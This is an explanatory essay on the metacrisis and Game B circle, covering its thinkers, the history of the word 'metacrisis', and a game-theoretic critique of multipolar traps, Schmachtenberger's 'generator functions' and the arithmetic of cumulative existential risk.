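# Multipolar traps in metacrisis and Game B thought

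## Who these thinkers are and where the word metacrisis came from

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competitors each gain by an act that leaves all of them worse off, and none can safely stop alone. Suppose a company makes waterproof coatings with PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that no natural process breaks down. A cleaner coating costs more, so if the company switches alone, its rivals take its customers and the river stays about as polluted as before. Every company reasons this way and keeps using PFAS, so all their managers end up drinking polluted water, even if none of them is malicious or careless.

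A loose circle of writers, podcast hosts and former technology executives has built a theory of civilization on cases like that. They think that climate change, arms races and the race to build advanced AI have the same structure as the coatings market. They trace existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) largely to such traps, and they doubt that anyone can remove the risks one at a time. They call the crises and their shared causes the "metacrisis".

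The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) states the view most bleakly. It points out that PFAS are a family of some 7 million substances, and that when regulators ban one, another replaces it. From this and similar records on fossil fuels, fisheries and drugs, the institute concludes that the best existing methods of improving the world are "themselves primary causes of the metacrisis". Rising totals of harm are weak evidence for this conclusion, because they don't show how much harm there would have been without the effort to stop it. The campaigns against leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, largely removed those substances, but a rising total for all toxic pollution hides this.

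### The people

Daniel Schmachtenberger is the best known of the circle. Helena's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a short biographical page, gives his field as social philosophy and lists catastrophic risk, institutional decay and collective action problems among his interests. His closest collaborator on the written work has been Zak Stein, a Harvard-trained philosopher of education. Jonathan Rowson is a chess grandmaster turned public philosopher whose essays did much to spread the word "metacrisis" in Britain. Nate Hagens left a career on Wall Street to study energy, and argues that the modern economy is rapidly using up a one-time supply of fossil fuel.

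Jim Rutt, Jordan Hall and Forrest Landry are in the part of the circle that talks about Game B, the movement's name for a hoped-for stable civilization organised around mutual gain. The movement calls the present civilization Game A. Hall, formerly Greenhall, ran the video-software company DivX. Landry is a philosopher and software engineer who argues that no method can keep an artificial general intelligence safe for long. Rutt made his career in the dot-com boom and chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complexity science. He died on 27 May 2026, aged 72. In an obituary, Rowson remembered him as a serious mind with a "fierce folksiness" who prepared thoroughly for his interviews and kept his guests alert.

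Rutt, who died in 2026, was a patron as well as a theorist. Laurenson, in *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building*, recalls that he kept an annual budget for anonymous "microgrants" to people in the milieu, and that he offered her one in 2024. She had met the Game B circle in 2013, not long before its first organised group broke up, and often found its conversations frustratingly abstract. Rutt seems to have wanted to fix this. He left unfinished a series of essays meant to clarify the whole idea, part of which a friend who commented under Rowson's obituary of him had seen earlier in 2026.

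### Where the ideas circulate

Schmachtenberger and Stein co-founded the Civilization Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and its publication, the Consilience Project. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* describes its main subject as public sensemaking, the process by which people work out together what is true and what matters before they choose. The project has no advertising or paywall. It has stopped publishing articles on a regular schedule but still promises occasional ones. The institute now describes its work as developing new methods for designing solutions. Perspectiva, the charity that Rowson founded with Tomas Björkman, publishes books and essays under the motto "Systems, Souls, and Society".

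Overlapping online communities with names such as integral, metamodern, regenerative and Game B surround these organisations. Joe Lightfoot called them the "liminal web" in 2021. In a 2025 white paper, *Mapping an Ecology of Integrative Approaches to Addressing the Meta-Crisis*, Nørgaard, Hedlund and Meglin call these communities "para-academic". The description fits because they borrow heavily from scholarship and some members hold doctorates, but few of their ideas have gone through peer review.

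Most people encounter these ideas through long recorded conversations. Rutt hosted *The Jim Rutt Show*. Hagens hosts *The Great Simplification*, where he and Schmachtenberger recorded an eight-part series between 2022 and 2024. Schmachtenberger's own site, Civilization Emerging, is mostly a collection of such recordings. One of them, a September 2023 discussion with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke at Merton College, Oxford, drew more than 400,000 views on YouTube, according to the overview essay *Metacrisis*.

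Long interviews are harder to assess than books. In a three-hour conversation, a speaker defines terms as he goes, gives figures from memory and supplies no references. The same word can have a slightly different meaning in another interview a year later. The searchable text is often a raw machine transcript, as with Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, which breaks the talk into subtitle-length lines. The hosts are also seldom adversarial. On a podcast from Neurohacker Collective, a company that Schmachtenberger helped to found, Jamie Wheal introduced him as "a dear friend and colleague".

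The Consilience Project attributes every article to a collective author, partly so that readers will judge the content instead of the personality behind it, and says that no piece necessarily represents the view of each team member. Readers therefore can't safely attribute a sentence in a Consilience article to Schmachtenberger. The material that is certainly his is mostly speech, and its audience comes largely for him. Any version of his argument with numbered premises is partly the work of whoever wrote it down.

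### From the "problematique" to the metacrisis

The idea of a metacrisis is older than the word. The Club of Rome's *The Predicament of Mankind* (1970) was a research proposal from an informal group of scientists, educators and business leaders. According to the website Laetus in Praesens, Hasan Ozbekhan directed the work, and the consultants included Alexander Christakis, Erich Jantsch and Aurelio Peccei.

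Their argument starts with language. People divide a tangled situation into separate "problems" and assume that each has its own solution. But the solution to one creates others. In the proposal's example, overpopulation and poverty grew when medicine lowered death rates in poor countries. Dividing the situation this way therefore produces a further problem that ordinary concepts cannot handle, a "meta-problem (or meta-system of problems)", which the club named the "problematique". The proposal illustrates it with a list of 49 items that begins with explosive population growth and ends with people's insufficient understanding of the other items.

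Much of *Reality Check* already appears in Ozbekhan's proposal, written 55 years earlier, including the suspicion that every partial cure makes the whole condition worse. The urgency is similar too. In the proposal, humanity had one to five years to act on nuclear escalation and five to seven on widening famine. Those deadlines had passed by 1977 and civilization has survived, which ought to make readers slower to accept a similar tone today. The club passed over Ozbekhan's plan and backed a computer-modelling study at MIT under Dennis Meadows, which produced *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

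The word "metacrisis" appears only occasionally before 2010, mostly in narrow senses. One article, for example, applied it to political stalemates in the Middle East. The *Metacrisis* overview credits a 2011 paper by Lane and van der Leeuw with the first use on a civilizational scale. This is hard to confirm, because a speaker in Integral Leadership Review's *The Cybernetics of Crisis and the Challenge of Sustainability* also warned of a "meta-crisis" deeper than what he called the current financial crisis, and the date of his talk is uncertain.

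Lane and van der Leeuw traced the financial, energy and climate crises to a single "social meta-crisis" in the way society organises innovation. *The Innovation Society, Sustainability, and ICT*, from their research project INSITE, describes a loop in which new technologies set off cascades of change, the cascades end in crises of sustainability, and society usually responds with more innovation, which sets off new cascades. The project's slides, *insite and social innovation*, describe a multipolar trap without using the term. They say nobody steps out of the loop because competition between firms and between national economies "dooms dawdlers to failure".

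The present circle's use of the word traces instead to a series of conferences in the early 2010s between followers of the philosophers Ken Wilber and Roy Bhaskar. Wilber's integral theory sorts every phenomenon by whether it is individual or collective and whether it is interior (felt or meant) or exterior (observable). Bhaskar's critical realism treats reality as layered, with hidden mechanisms beneath the events people see. A 2015 volume from these meetings, *Metatheory for the 21st Century*, adopted "metacrisis" as its preferred term. Its editors wanted a word that covered both the political, economic and ecological crises and the beliefs, values and worldviews through which people interpret them.

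The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst arrived at the same word independently in *The Politics of Virtue* (2016), where they described a "meta-crisis of liberalism". They argued that liberal thought redefined human beings as isolated individuals, and that liberal practice then replaced the search for mutual recognition with the pursuit of wealth, power and pleasure. In their view, this led to economic instability and ecological damage. Rowson first came across the word in their book.

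Stein had attended the conferences and contributed a chapter to the 2015 volume. He later defined the metacrisis as four interwoven crises of meaning, sensemaking, capability and legitimacy, all rooted in how one generation educates the next. Schmachtenberger probably took the word from this setting, since he worked closely with Stein and had a long-standing interest in integral theory.

Schmachtenberger kept the word "metacrisis" but explains the crisis first by incentives, drawing on Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on multipolar traps. Stein looks instead to education, and Milbank and Pabst to a bad idea of the person. Schmachtenberger argues that an AI company that adopted a wise and cautious culture would lose its market to a company that moved faster, so changing culture without changing incentives may achieve nothing. Members of the circle still disagree about whether incentives or culture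 are the more fundamental cause. Depending on who is speaking, "the metacrisis" can therefore mean a failure of coordination, of education or of the soul.

### Metacrisis and polycrisis

"Polycrisis" is far more widely used in public life than "metacrisis". Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used it in *Homeland Earth*, the historian Adam Tooze popularised it, and the *Financial Times* chose it as the word to describe 2022. It refers to several crises that interact and worsen one another, whether or not they share a root cause. In *Prefixing the World*, Rowson gives a working threshold of at least three systems in crisis at once, each disturbing the others, as health, finance and schooling did during the pandemic.

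Rowson thinks the word "polycrisis" does harm because it "fetishizes complexity" and turns people into spectators of a world that is spinning out of control. He defines the metacrisis instead as a root cause "at once singular and plural", a many-sided delusion about reality that runs through all the major crises. He prefers "metacrisis" partly because he believes it motivates people by showing them something they can work on. It may well do so, but that wouldn't make it an accurate description of the world. He also concedes that "meta" has little fixed meaning of its own and works mainly as a "perspective-shifting manoeuvre", which makes the term harder to defend as a diagnosis.

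Writers in the circle distinguish metacrisis from polycrisis by two tests, whether the crises share an underlying cause and whether the account includes inner life, meaning psychology, culture and spirit. Schmachtenberger's version rests on the first test and Rowson's on both. Nicholas Hedlund, who helped to edit the 2015 volume, finds causes in every dimension at once (psychological, cultural, biological and socio-ecological), and the *Metacrisis* overview asks whether so broad a view still differs from polycrisis. Hedlund answers that polycrisis leaves out the interior side. That does not seem enough, because a theorist of polycrisis could add anxiety or distrust to the list of interacting systems without changing the theory.

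The claim of a shared cause separates the two, and it is harder to establish. In the pandemic, the virus led schools to close, which kept parents from work. Each problem caused the next, so explaining them requires no common source. Anyone who uses "metacrisis" in Schmachtenberger's sense also has to show that the same dynamic drives crises that barely affect one another, such as overfishing and nuclear arms, so that weakening it would relieve both.

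### Rationalists and effective altruists

Two better-known communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, worry about many of the same dangers. The rationalists gathered around the websites LessWrong and Slate Star Codex and try to reason well under uncertainty, often with explicit probabilities. Effective altruists ask where a given amount of money or work will do the most good. Both approaches favour breaking problems into parts, such as estimating the risks from engineered pandemics and from AI, comparing them, and funding work accordingly. The metacrisis circle thinks that breaking problems up this way is a large part of the trouble. Unlike the metacrisis circle, rationalists and effective altruists argue mainly in written posts, where strangers can object to a particular line.

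The two sides overlap most on AI and multipolar traps, a term the rationalist blogger Alexander made popular. Schmachtenberger also got the vocabulary of existential risk from the rationalist side. Nørgaard and colleagues list AI safety, effective altruism and longtermism among the neighbouring fields that study large-scale risk.

Less seems to have travelled back. Someone started a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective*. One commenter guessed that the poster might be the first there to look into the subject properly and said the concept seemed "pretty sus", but also invited a well-written review and predicted that people would read it. A single thread is weak evidence about a whole community.

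Something other than unfamiliarity may keep the groups apart. Nørgaard and colleagues sort worldviews into a developmental sequence (traditional, modern, postmodern, integrative) and hold that modern thinkers tend to misjudge the metacrisis because of "underlying cognitive-epistemic constraints". They also warn their own side against being convinced that one framework is right about everything. Still, an effective altruist who asks for a cost-effectiveness estimate could easily feel that the request is being dismissed as a sign of a lower stage of development, and few people keep talking for long when they feel that way.

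## Multipolar traps

In a 2019 conversation with Rutt, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger calls the multipolar trap a generalisation that covers the tragedy of the commons (users ruin a resource they share), the arms race and the race to the bottom (competitors keep lowering a standard to stay ahead). In all of these, someone can do something that harms everybody in the long run but gives them a large advantage in the short run, large enough that customers keep buying and employees keep turning up. Unless a law forbids the act, everyone else has to copy it or lose. His examples include a business that stops dealing with its water pollution, and people who fell trees faster than they need the timber because the other side will fell the trees if they don't.

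In a 2022 conversation with Hagens on The Great Simplification, he said more starkly that short-term winning forces everyone into the race even if the race makes the entire system "self-terminate in the long term". The outcome is milder in the 2019 interview's example of polluted water, where the fish die, everyone does worse, and somebody then makes money selling water purifiers. A trap can therefore be harmful without being terminal, and showing that a particular trap is terminal requires a separate argument.

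### What Alexander wrote

Schmachtenberger took the term from Alexander. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes a competition to optimise for some X in which contestants can do better at X by sacrificing some other value. Those who do so prosper, while the rest die out. Eventually everyone has about the same relative position as before but is worse off in absolute terms, and the process repeats with another value. Alexander named this process Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

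One of his fourteen examples is an island of rats that make art. They breed until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging and outbreeds the rest, and after some generations no rat makes art. Sects that try to ration the island's nuts lose out in the same way. Eventually the nuts run out, most of the rats die and the cycle starts again.

Alexander's list and Schmachtenberger's talks both include arms races, races to the bottom and cancer cells that outgrow their host. Schmachtenberger also uses the name Moloch, and the page for his video with Boeree, *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, calls Moloch "the God of unhealthy competition". Alexander worries mostly about losing values, while Schmachtenberger worries mostly about whether the whole system survives. A civilization that lasted a million years without art or love would be what Alexander fears, but it would not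 have self-terminated. Schmachtenberger also added the contrast between short and long term. Alexander's definition doesn't need it, because the rats in his example lose their art even if every one of them is far-sighted.

Alexander also asked why the world has not reached the bottom already. Sometimes there are resources to spare, so nobody has to sacrifice everything to survive. Sometimes cruelty is counterproductive, as when a starved slave works badly. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to satisfy its customers and attract workers, which limits how far it can cut quality and wages. People also coordinate through governments, guilds, friendships and social codes. Anyone who claims that a particular trap will continue to the bottom has to explain why none of these will stop it.

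### Ten firms on a river

Ten firms share a river. Each can save 5 a year by dumping its waste untreated, and each firm that dumps costs all ten firms 1 apiece, itself included. A firm that dumps therefore gains 4 whatever the others do:

| Other firms that dump | Result for a firm that treats its waste | Result for a firm that dumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −5 |

If all ten follow this reasoning, each saves 5, loses 10 and ends at −5, whereas each would have ended at 0 if all ten had treated their waste. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has one choice that gives them the best result whatever the others do, but when all of them make it, each ends up worse off than if none had.

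A fine above 4 makes treating waste the better choice. With a fine of 4.5, dumping leaves a firm 0.5 worse off in every row, so all ten treat their waste and none is fined. If inspectors catch only one dumper in four, the fine has to exceed 16. In Rutt's version of this remedy, the television gangster Tony Soprano promises to kill anyone who defects. Schmachtenberger agreed that people solve the dilemma in roughly this way, by adding a punishment from outside the game that is worse than anything in it.

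Alexander had described a larger case in an essay from about 2012, republished as Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand fish farms on a lake each earn $1,000 a month, minus $1 for every farm that pollutes. A filter costs $300 a month. Each farm makes $700 if they all filter and nothing if none do, but the first farmer to switch off his filter makes $999. The farmers sign a pact, but one stays out, the others see him getting rich, and the pact collapses. Alexander concludes that the most profitable solution is for somebody to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force.

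In the river example, at least, a king may be unnecessary. If six firms treat their waste and four dump, the six end at −4 each, which is still better than the −5 each firm gets when all ten dump. The six could sign a contract that binds them only once six firms have joined. With exactly six signatures, any firm that withdraws ends the deal and falls back to −5, so it stays. The four outsiders do best, at 1 each. The arrangement is unfair and needs a court to enforce the contract, but it doesn't need anyone with power over firms that never signed.

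### When the firms only lack trust

Now suppose that a large customer pays every firm a bonus of 6 if the river is completely clean, which requires all ten to treat their waste. If the other nine do so, a firm gets 6 by treating and 4 by dumping, so it treats. If even one other firm dumps, no one gets the bonus, and dumping is again better by 4. The situation is therefore stable both when all ten firms treat their waste and when all ten dump it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the others to stay with the group has no reason to leave it, and would do so only for fear that another will go off after a hare.

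The fear that others won't cooperate can be reasonable. A firm that treats its waste gains 2 if all the others do too and loses 4 if any of them doesn't, so it should treat only if it puts the chance of unanimity above two-thirds. If it judges its nine rivals separately, it has to be about 96% sure of each one. A fine would work, but inspections that everyone can see, or a pledge that takes effect only when all ten firms have signed, would be enough. Economists call such a pledge an assurance contract. In a LessWrong discussion, *Soooo.... why doesn't someone build an app for this??*, a commenter described a website for these contracts whose demonstration asked fifty people to agree to buy a coffee for the next customer, and noted that getting people to use the contracts "seems like another coordination problem". It should be an easier one, since signers risk almost nothing until enough others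 have signed.

Some of Alexander's cases look more like stag hunts than prisoner's dilemmas. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. If the whole population stopped at once, nobody would be tempted to start again. Punishment sustains this trap, so a stronger enforcer would make it harder to escape. Similarly, he says that individual researchers have no incentive to adopt better statistical methods alone, but would do so if everybody else did.

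Boycotts combine the two games. In Alexander's example, a company with a million customers makes $10 million a year from some horrible act. Each customer spends $100 a year there and would pay $50 more elsewhere, so a boycott costs the company more than the act earns only if more than 100,000 people join. A customer who expects too few others to join would expect to waste her $50 by boycotting. If she expects more than enough to join, she can keep buying the cheaper product and leave the boycott to them. A conditional pledge removes the risk of wasting the $50 but not the incentive to free-ride.

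### When the firms meet again

Real firms on a river will usually still be there next year. In the original example of ten firms, without the bonus, suppose each firm treats its waste as long as all ten did so the year before, and otherwise dumps for good. A firm that cheats gains 4 once and then loses 5 in every later year, because all ten are now dumping. Cheating brings no net gain if the firm values a gain next year at least 4/9 as much as the same gain this year, which most businesses do. This requires no fines or signed agreement, and the threat is believable because dumping is each firm's best response once the others have started.

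Reciprocity works only if the other firms notice cheating. A firm that values each year at 90% of the one before will cooperate if its rivals would discover cheating within seven years, but will cheat if they would take eight. Reciprocity is also clumsier among ten firms than between two, because the only way to punish one offender is to pollute the water for everyone. It does not guarantee cooperation either, because if all ten firms expect dumping forever, they will dump forever.

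Schmachtenberger uses this kind of reasoning himself. He told Rutt that in a tribe of up to about 150 people, everyone sees what everyone else does, so lying and conspiring bring no advantage. They become advantageous when groups are large enough for people to be strangers and to act unseen. Alexander's first example, by contrast, is a pair of "very dumb libertarians" who keep ending up at mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. By jokingly calling them dumb, Alexander concedes that cleverer players in the same position might have managed without a ruler.

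### One label, several remedies

Writers who use the term often ignore these differences. Goedecke, writing on Alexander's influence among AI researchers, describes multipolar traps as prisoner's dilemmas and adds that in the long run the only way out is to become unipolar, meaning that a single power enforces cooperation. That claim is too strong even for the river, where six firms could begin cooperating with a court's help. In a stag hunt, an inspector would be enough. It is as easy to make the opposite mistake and rely on promises in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if ten firms in a one-off game sincerely promise to cooperate, each still gains 4 by breaking its promise. Schmachtenberger encourages the confusion by using "coordination problem" and "prisoner's dilemma" almost interchangeably in the Rutt interview.

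Boeree's suggestion on the podcast Clearer Thinking that Moloch can also be thought of as "negative sum games" is too broad. A burglary is negative-sum if the victim loses more than the burglar gains, but the burglar isn't trapped. Zvi Mowshowitz comes closer in *Moloch Hasn’t Won*, where he describes all fourteen of Alexander's scenarios as "bad equilibria", states that persist because nobody can improve their own position by changing course alone. This description fits the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the repeated game, but it is too general to suggest a remedy.

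Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume total selfishness, and that 95% selfishness might be enough for niceness to win. Suppose this means that each firm counts its rivals' losses at 5% of its own. On the river, dumping gains a firm 4 and costs the other nine a total of 9, which the firm counts as 0.45, so it still dumps. With a hundred firms and the same cost to each, the harm to others is 99, which the firm counts as 4.95, so it stops. Nintil could therefore be right about acts that do great harm for a small gain, but wrong about the fish farms, where $299 of profit still outweighs 5% of $999.

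### Hard cases

Overfishing is a good example of a multipolar trap. In Alexander's account of the northern cod, the fishermen worried about a collapse, but none wanted to catch less, because competitors would catch the fish they left. Within one season, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Over many seasons, the same boats return to the same water, so reciprocity may develop, particularly in a small harbour where everyone can see the catch. But as the stock shrinks, the fishermen have smaller future catches to protect, so this reason for restraint weakens as restraint becomes more necessary.

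Advertising is a harder case. Rutt proposed a 200% tax on it because he thinks psychologically informed advertising invents demand. Two soap makers whose campaigns cancel out are in a trap, since both would be richer if both stopped. But price cuts create the same kind of trap. Each seller gains by undercutting the other, and both end up poorer, while their customers benefit. Competition law exists partly to stop sellers from escaping that trap. "All of them worse off" refers to the competitors, and the rest of society is sometimes better off if they stay in the trap.

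Firms can also do harm without being in a trap. Suppose each firm that dumps in the river costs every firm only 0.3, and most of the damage falls on a town downstream. If all ten dump, each firm now ends 2 ahead. An industry pact won't help, since none of them wants one. Schmachtenberger's phrase about harm to "the whole" covers this case too. Alexander's FAQ separates the two. It lists the fish farms under coordination problems, and lists under externalities a man who sells his house to a careless wasp farmer, whose insects then sting the neighbours. The distinction matters because people who profit from a harm will resist a rule that people trapped in one would welcome.

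Building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma, if each state wants an advantage over the other, or a stag hunt, if each would happily disarm alongside a rival it could inspect. Firing them is neither once both sides can retaliate, because a first strike would no longer benefit the attacker. Schmachtenberger observes that nobody can force a nuclear state to disarm. Mutual threat has still restrained such states so far without any authority above them, but the risk of accident or misjudgement remains. They are trapped only if they would be better off with no nuclear weapons anywhere, and people who credit deterrence with preventing large wars deny that.

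A race with a single winner can change from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt as the stakes change. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. A careless firm always beats a careful one, but if either or both are careless, there is a 20% risk of a disaster that destroys the prize and costs each firm 100. A firm that is careless alone can expect 60, which is better than 50, so both are careless and each can expect only 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the disaster instead costs each firm 200, a firm that is careless alone can expect only 40. Two careful firms then have no reason to change, and the race is a stag hunt. Persuading both firms that the danger is greater would have the same effect.

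Distrust can restore the prisoner's dilemma. Schmachtenberger described to Hagens a developer of AI or gene-editing technology who thinks, "I'm more ethical than the other guy", and so cuts corners to win and steer the field. If each firm counts its rival's victory as a loss of 30, mutual care is worth only 35, while a lone careless firm still gets 40. Reciprocity helps little, because there may be no next round in which to retaliate once somebody has won.

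### What the term adds

Rutt told Schmachtenberger that the multipolar trap seemed "a slight generalization" of existing ideas in game theory. He was right about the mathematics, and even "slight" may overstate the difference. Economists already used the term "collective action problem" for cases in which a group would gain if everyone contributed but each member would rather leave it to the others. The *Metacrisis* overview attributes the novelty to Alexander's decision to look at such failures through evolution and world history.

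In a 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger illustrates a multipolar trap with the plough, as a thought experiment rather than exact history. Some cultures believed in the spirit of the buffalo and would not castrate an animal and whip it across a field all day. The cultures that did so grew more food, had more children, survived bad years and won any conflict. The plough became "obligate", as he puts it, because those who refused it lost, even though nobody had to reason like a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

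In an ordinary collective action problem, someone who cooperates alone may be able to keep doing so. A woman who gives up flying to slow climate change loses some convenience and makes almost no difference to the temperature, but she can avoid flying for the rest of her life. A firm on the river that treats its waste while others dump theirs makes 5 less profit than each of them every year. If investors close the least profitable firm each year, the firms that treat their waste will disappear first, and persuading a few more managers to do the same will only add to the closures.

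This is a real addition, but it applies only where abstainers are displaced. Alexander recognized this limit and set apart the last four of his fourteen examples, including bad statistics in science and subsidies to corporations, as cases where competition is too weak to drive everyone to the bottom and resources are merely wasted. The terms "collective action problem" and "bad equilibrium" already described those cases adequately.

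## Generator functions of existential risk

Schmachtenberger thinks that multipolar traps, and most other ways civilization could end, come from a few "generator functions", his term for underlying dynamics that each produce many catastrophic risks. His simplest illustration is a perverse incentive. If people can make money from cattle but not from wild birds, they will turn wild land into farms. A campaign that saves one marsh doesn't change the incentive, so farmers still have the same reason to drain the next.

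In his 2019 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Daniel Schmachtenberger gave three generators. The first is rivalrous games multiplied by exponential technology. In a rivalrous game, a group tries to get ahead in a way that can harm outsiders or damage something everyone shares. When one group uses a new invention to win, its rivals copy it and improve on it. The advantage disappears, but everyone can now do more harm. He concluded that such games "self-terminate".

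The second generator is complicated systems that consume the complex systems they depend on. In his usage, a complex system organises and repairs itself, as a forest or a body does. A complicated one, such as a laptop, is built to a design and stays broken until someone repairs it. People turn a tree into planks and the planks into a house, neither of which will grow back after a fire. As the built world expands, people replace self-repairing things with fragile ones and run more and more energy through them.

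The third is less tidy because it combines two claims. Schmachtenberger first observes that breaking things is easier than building them, which he connects to the second law of thermodynamics. He then makes a different claim, close to the Club of Rome's, that narrow solutions cause bigger problems elsewhere. The plough relieved local famines but contributed to desertification. The internal combustion engine rid cities of horse manure but brought oil spills, climate change and wars over oil. Unlike arson, which exploits the ease of destruction, these harms can result even from a conscientious engineer's work.

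### Lions with drift nets

The first generator is based on a contrast between evolution and technology that Schmachtenberger largely credits to Landry. Mutations occur at roughly similar rates throughout an ecosystem. If some lions become faster, they catch the slowest gazelles, and the fastest gazelles survive to breed. Predator and prey improve together, so their rivalry doesn't destroy either species. Power is also fairly even among animals of the same species. Schmachtenberger guesses that the most formidable lion is at most twice as formidable as the median one, while a president may command billions of times the killing power of an ordinary citizen.

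People who understand an abstract principle such as sharpness can design a better blade the same day, without waiting for genetic mutations. A predator whose abilities improved that quickly could eat all its prey and then starve. On the podcast Future Thinkers, Schmachtenberger said that great white sharks would have driven themselves extinct long ago if they had been able to make mile-long drift nets. Most predators are also confined to one habitat, but people who overhunted a region could change their clothing and move to another.

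Nature is less balanced than this suggests. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, Schmachtenberger himself pointed out that an invasive species can devastate an ecosystem where it did not evolve. The contrast also explains the damage people do to nature much better than the damage they do to one another. A state can restore the balance with a rival by copying its missiles, and by his own account soon will, whereas fish can't copy a drift net. Two well-matched states may still destroy each other, but the comparison with lions and gazelles doesn't explain why they would. Even helpless fish aren't certain to be wiped out, since people who want to keep catching them can invent quotas and nets with wider mesh.

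### A list that changes

The number of generators varies between accounts. Schmachtenberger gave only the first two in the Future Thinkers interview. Prljic (2019), in *Solving a generation functions of existential risk*, a forum post of 1 February, recommended that three-part series and listed the same topics, so the shorter list was already circulating by then and the third generator may be a later addition. Schmachtenberger's own written version, Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, also has two. He argues that a gap between causation and choice underlies both. In his view, science has taught people how to bring about almost anything, but no equally solid ethics guides them in deciding what to bring about, so they fall back on trying to win.

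Other candidates appear elsewhere:

- Speaking to Future Thinkers, he offered a further "lens" on the same cause. As organisations grow, each new member adds less to what the group can do, until members gain more by working for themselves.
- Show notes for an earlier interview, in P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Designing Post-Capitalist Systems To Manage Existential Risk*, give a breakdown in sensemaking as a problem underlying many human-made risks.
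- An article about his views, What Is Emerging's *rise of the emergentsia 2 feeling gobschmacht about the phase shift*, adds ignorance of existential risk, which it calls both a multiplier and a generator of that risk.
- With Fridman, he divided the risks into deliberate harm to rivals and unintended side effects, and called fragility a source of catastrophic risk in its own right.

The episode description for Emerge's *Utopia or Bust* also refers to three generator functions. In a 2022 conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger said that his generator functions and Hagens's "superorganism", which describes the world economy as a single energy-hungry creature, were the same thing seen through different lenses.

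Anyone who explains an idea for years will rephrase it, and most of these versions include rivalry combined with powerful technology. But if they all described the same cause, they should call for similar remedies. Instead, a lack of ethics calls for philosophy and education, while a factory that discharges mercury needs a filter. The changes matter most for his claim that the list covers every risk, which nobody can prove while the list keeps changing.

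### The argument in steps

The first generator contains the main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People, companies and states compete in ways that harm one another or the things they share.
2. Technology multiplies that harm, and its power grows exponentially.
3. Nobody can stop this growth.
4. The world can absorb only a finite amount of harm.
5. So unless the competition ends, it will eventually destroy civilization.

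The first premise is true if "rivalrous" is defined broadly enough. Schmachtenberger includes any game whose winner "reserves the right" to win at someone else's expense, which covers every nation state and every company with a private balance sheet. But two bakeries competing for customers also reserve that right, and the worst result is usually that one of them closes. Rivals also produce some of the remedies, as when drug companies race to develop a vaccine. The conclusion follows only if competition does more harm than it helps repair.

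The second premise is that power and harm rise together. They often do, but the campaign against leaded petrol succeeded while the number of cars kept rising. The third premise, that nobody can "put the cat back in the bag", is plausible for technology as a whole but less so for particular technologies. Even delaying a technology is useful if people use the extra time for protection.

As for the fourth, finite limits work differently for pollution and for war. Pollution accumulates. Suppose a lake clears 5% of its poison every year while the factories around it add 10 tonnes. The load settles at 200 tonnes, where the lake clears as much as the factories add. If the factories discharge 3% more each year, the load grows without limit. If their output grows by 3% a year but they cut the poison per unit of output by 4% a year, the load eventually falls. Economic growth on a finite planet is therefore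 fatal only if the harm grows with it.

The danger of war doesn't accumulate in this way. Enough warheads to destroy civilization ten times over are not ten times worse than enough to destroy it once. The danger depends on the chance each year that somebody will use them.

### Adding up the years

If civilization's chance of destroying itself stays at 1% a year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost none of surviving a thousand years. Any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to the same end. But at one in a million a year, the average time before that happens would be a million years, so the claim that a civilization "will eventually self-terminate" means little without an estimate of the annual risk.

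The outlook is very different if the risk falls. Suppose it is 1% a year for ten years, 0.5% for the next ten, and keeps halving every decade:

| Yearly risk | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1%, doubling every decade | 73% | 0.0003% | 0% |

In the second row, nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades. In the third, the risk starts at a tenth of its level in the other rows, and civilization probably survives for half a century before its chances of survival fall sharply.

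A falling risk isn't always enough to make lasting survival possible. If the chance of disaster is one half in the first century, one third in the second, one quarter in the third and so on, the chance of surviving the first three is one quarter, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as more centuries pass. To keep it from shrinking to zero, protection has to improve fast enough that the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total.

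Schmachtenberger's argument therefore also needs the premise that protection cannot outpace destructive power. Protection here includes anything that makes a disaster less likely or less damaging, from treaties and vaccines to spare transformers for the power grid. He clearly believes something close to this premise. In The Great Simplification (2022), he said that catastrophic risks become more numerous and more probable every year, with more ways for one to set off another. Civilization Emerging's *Existential Risk* describes the dangers as "not just increasing but accelerating". If both statements are right, the third row of the table applies, but they describe a trend without showing that it must continue.

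He gave Fridman some evidence for it. After 1945, mutual deterrence, new international institutions and growing trade helped keep the superpowers from fighting each other directly for 75 years. But eight or nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and other weapons are far easier to make. In one of his examples, somebody used a commercial drone and a homemade thermite bomb to cause huge destruction at a Ukrainian munitions site. Deterrence is fairly simple between two states, but with many states and many kinds of weapon, the victim of an attack may not know whom to hit back. This is a good reason to doubt that the old protections will work for new weapons, though rivals could still invent new protections, as they did after 1945.

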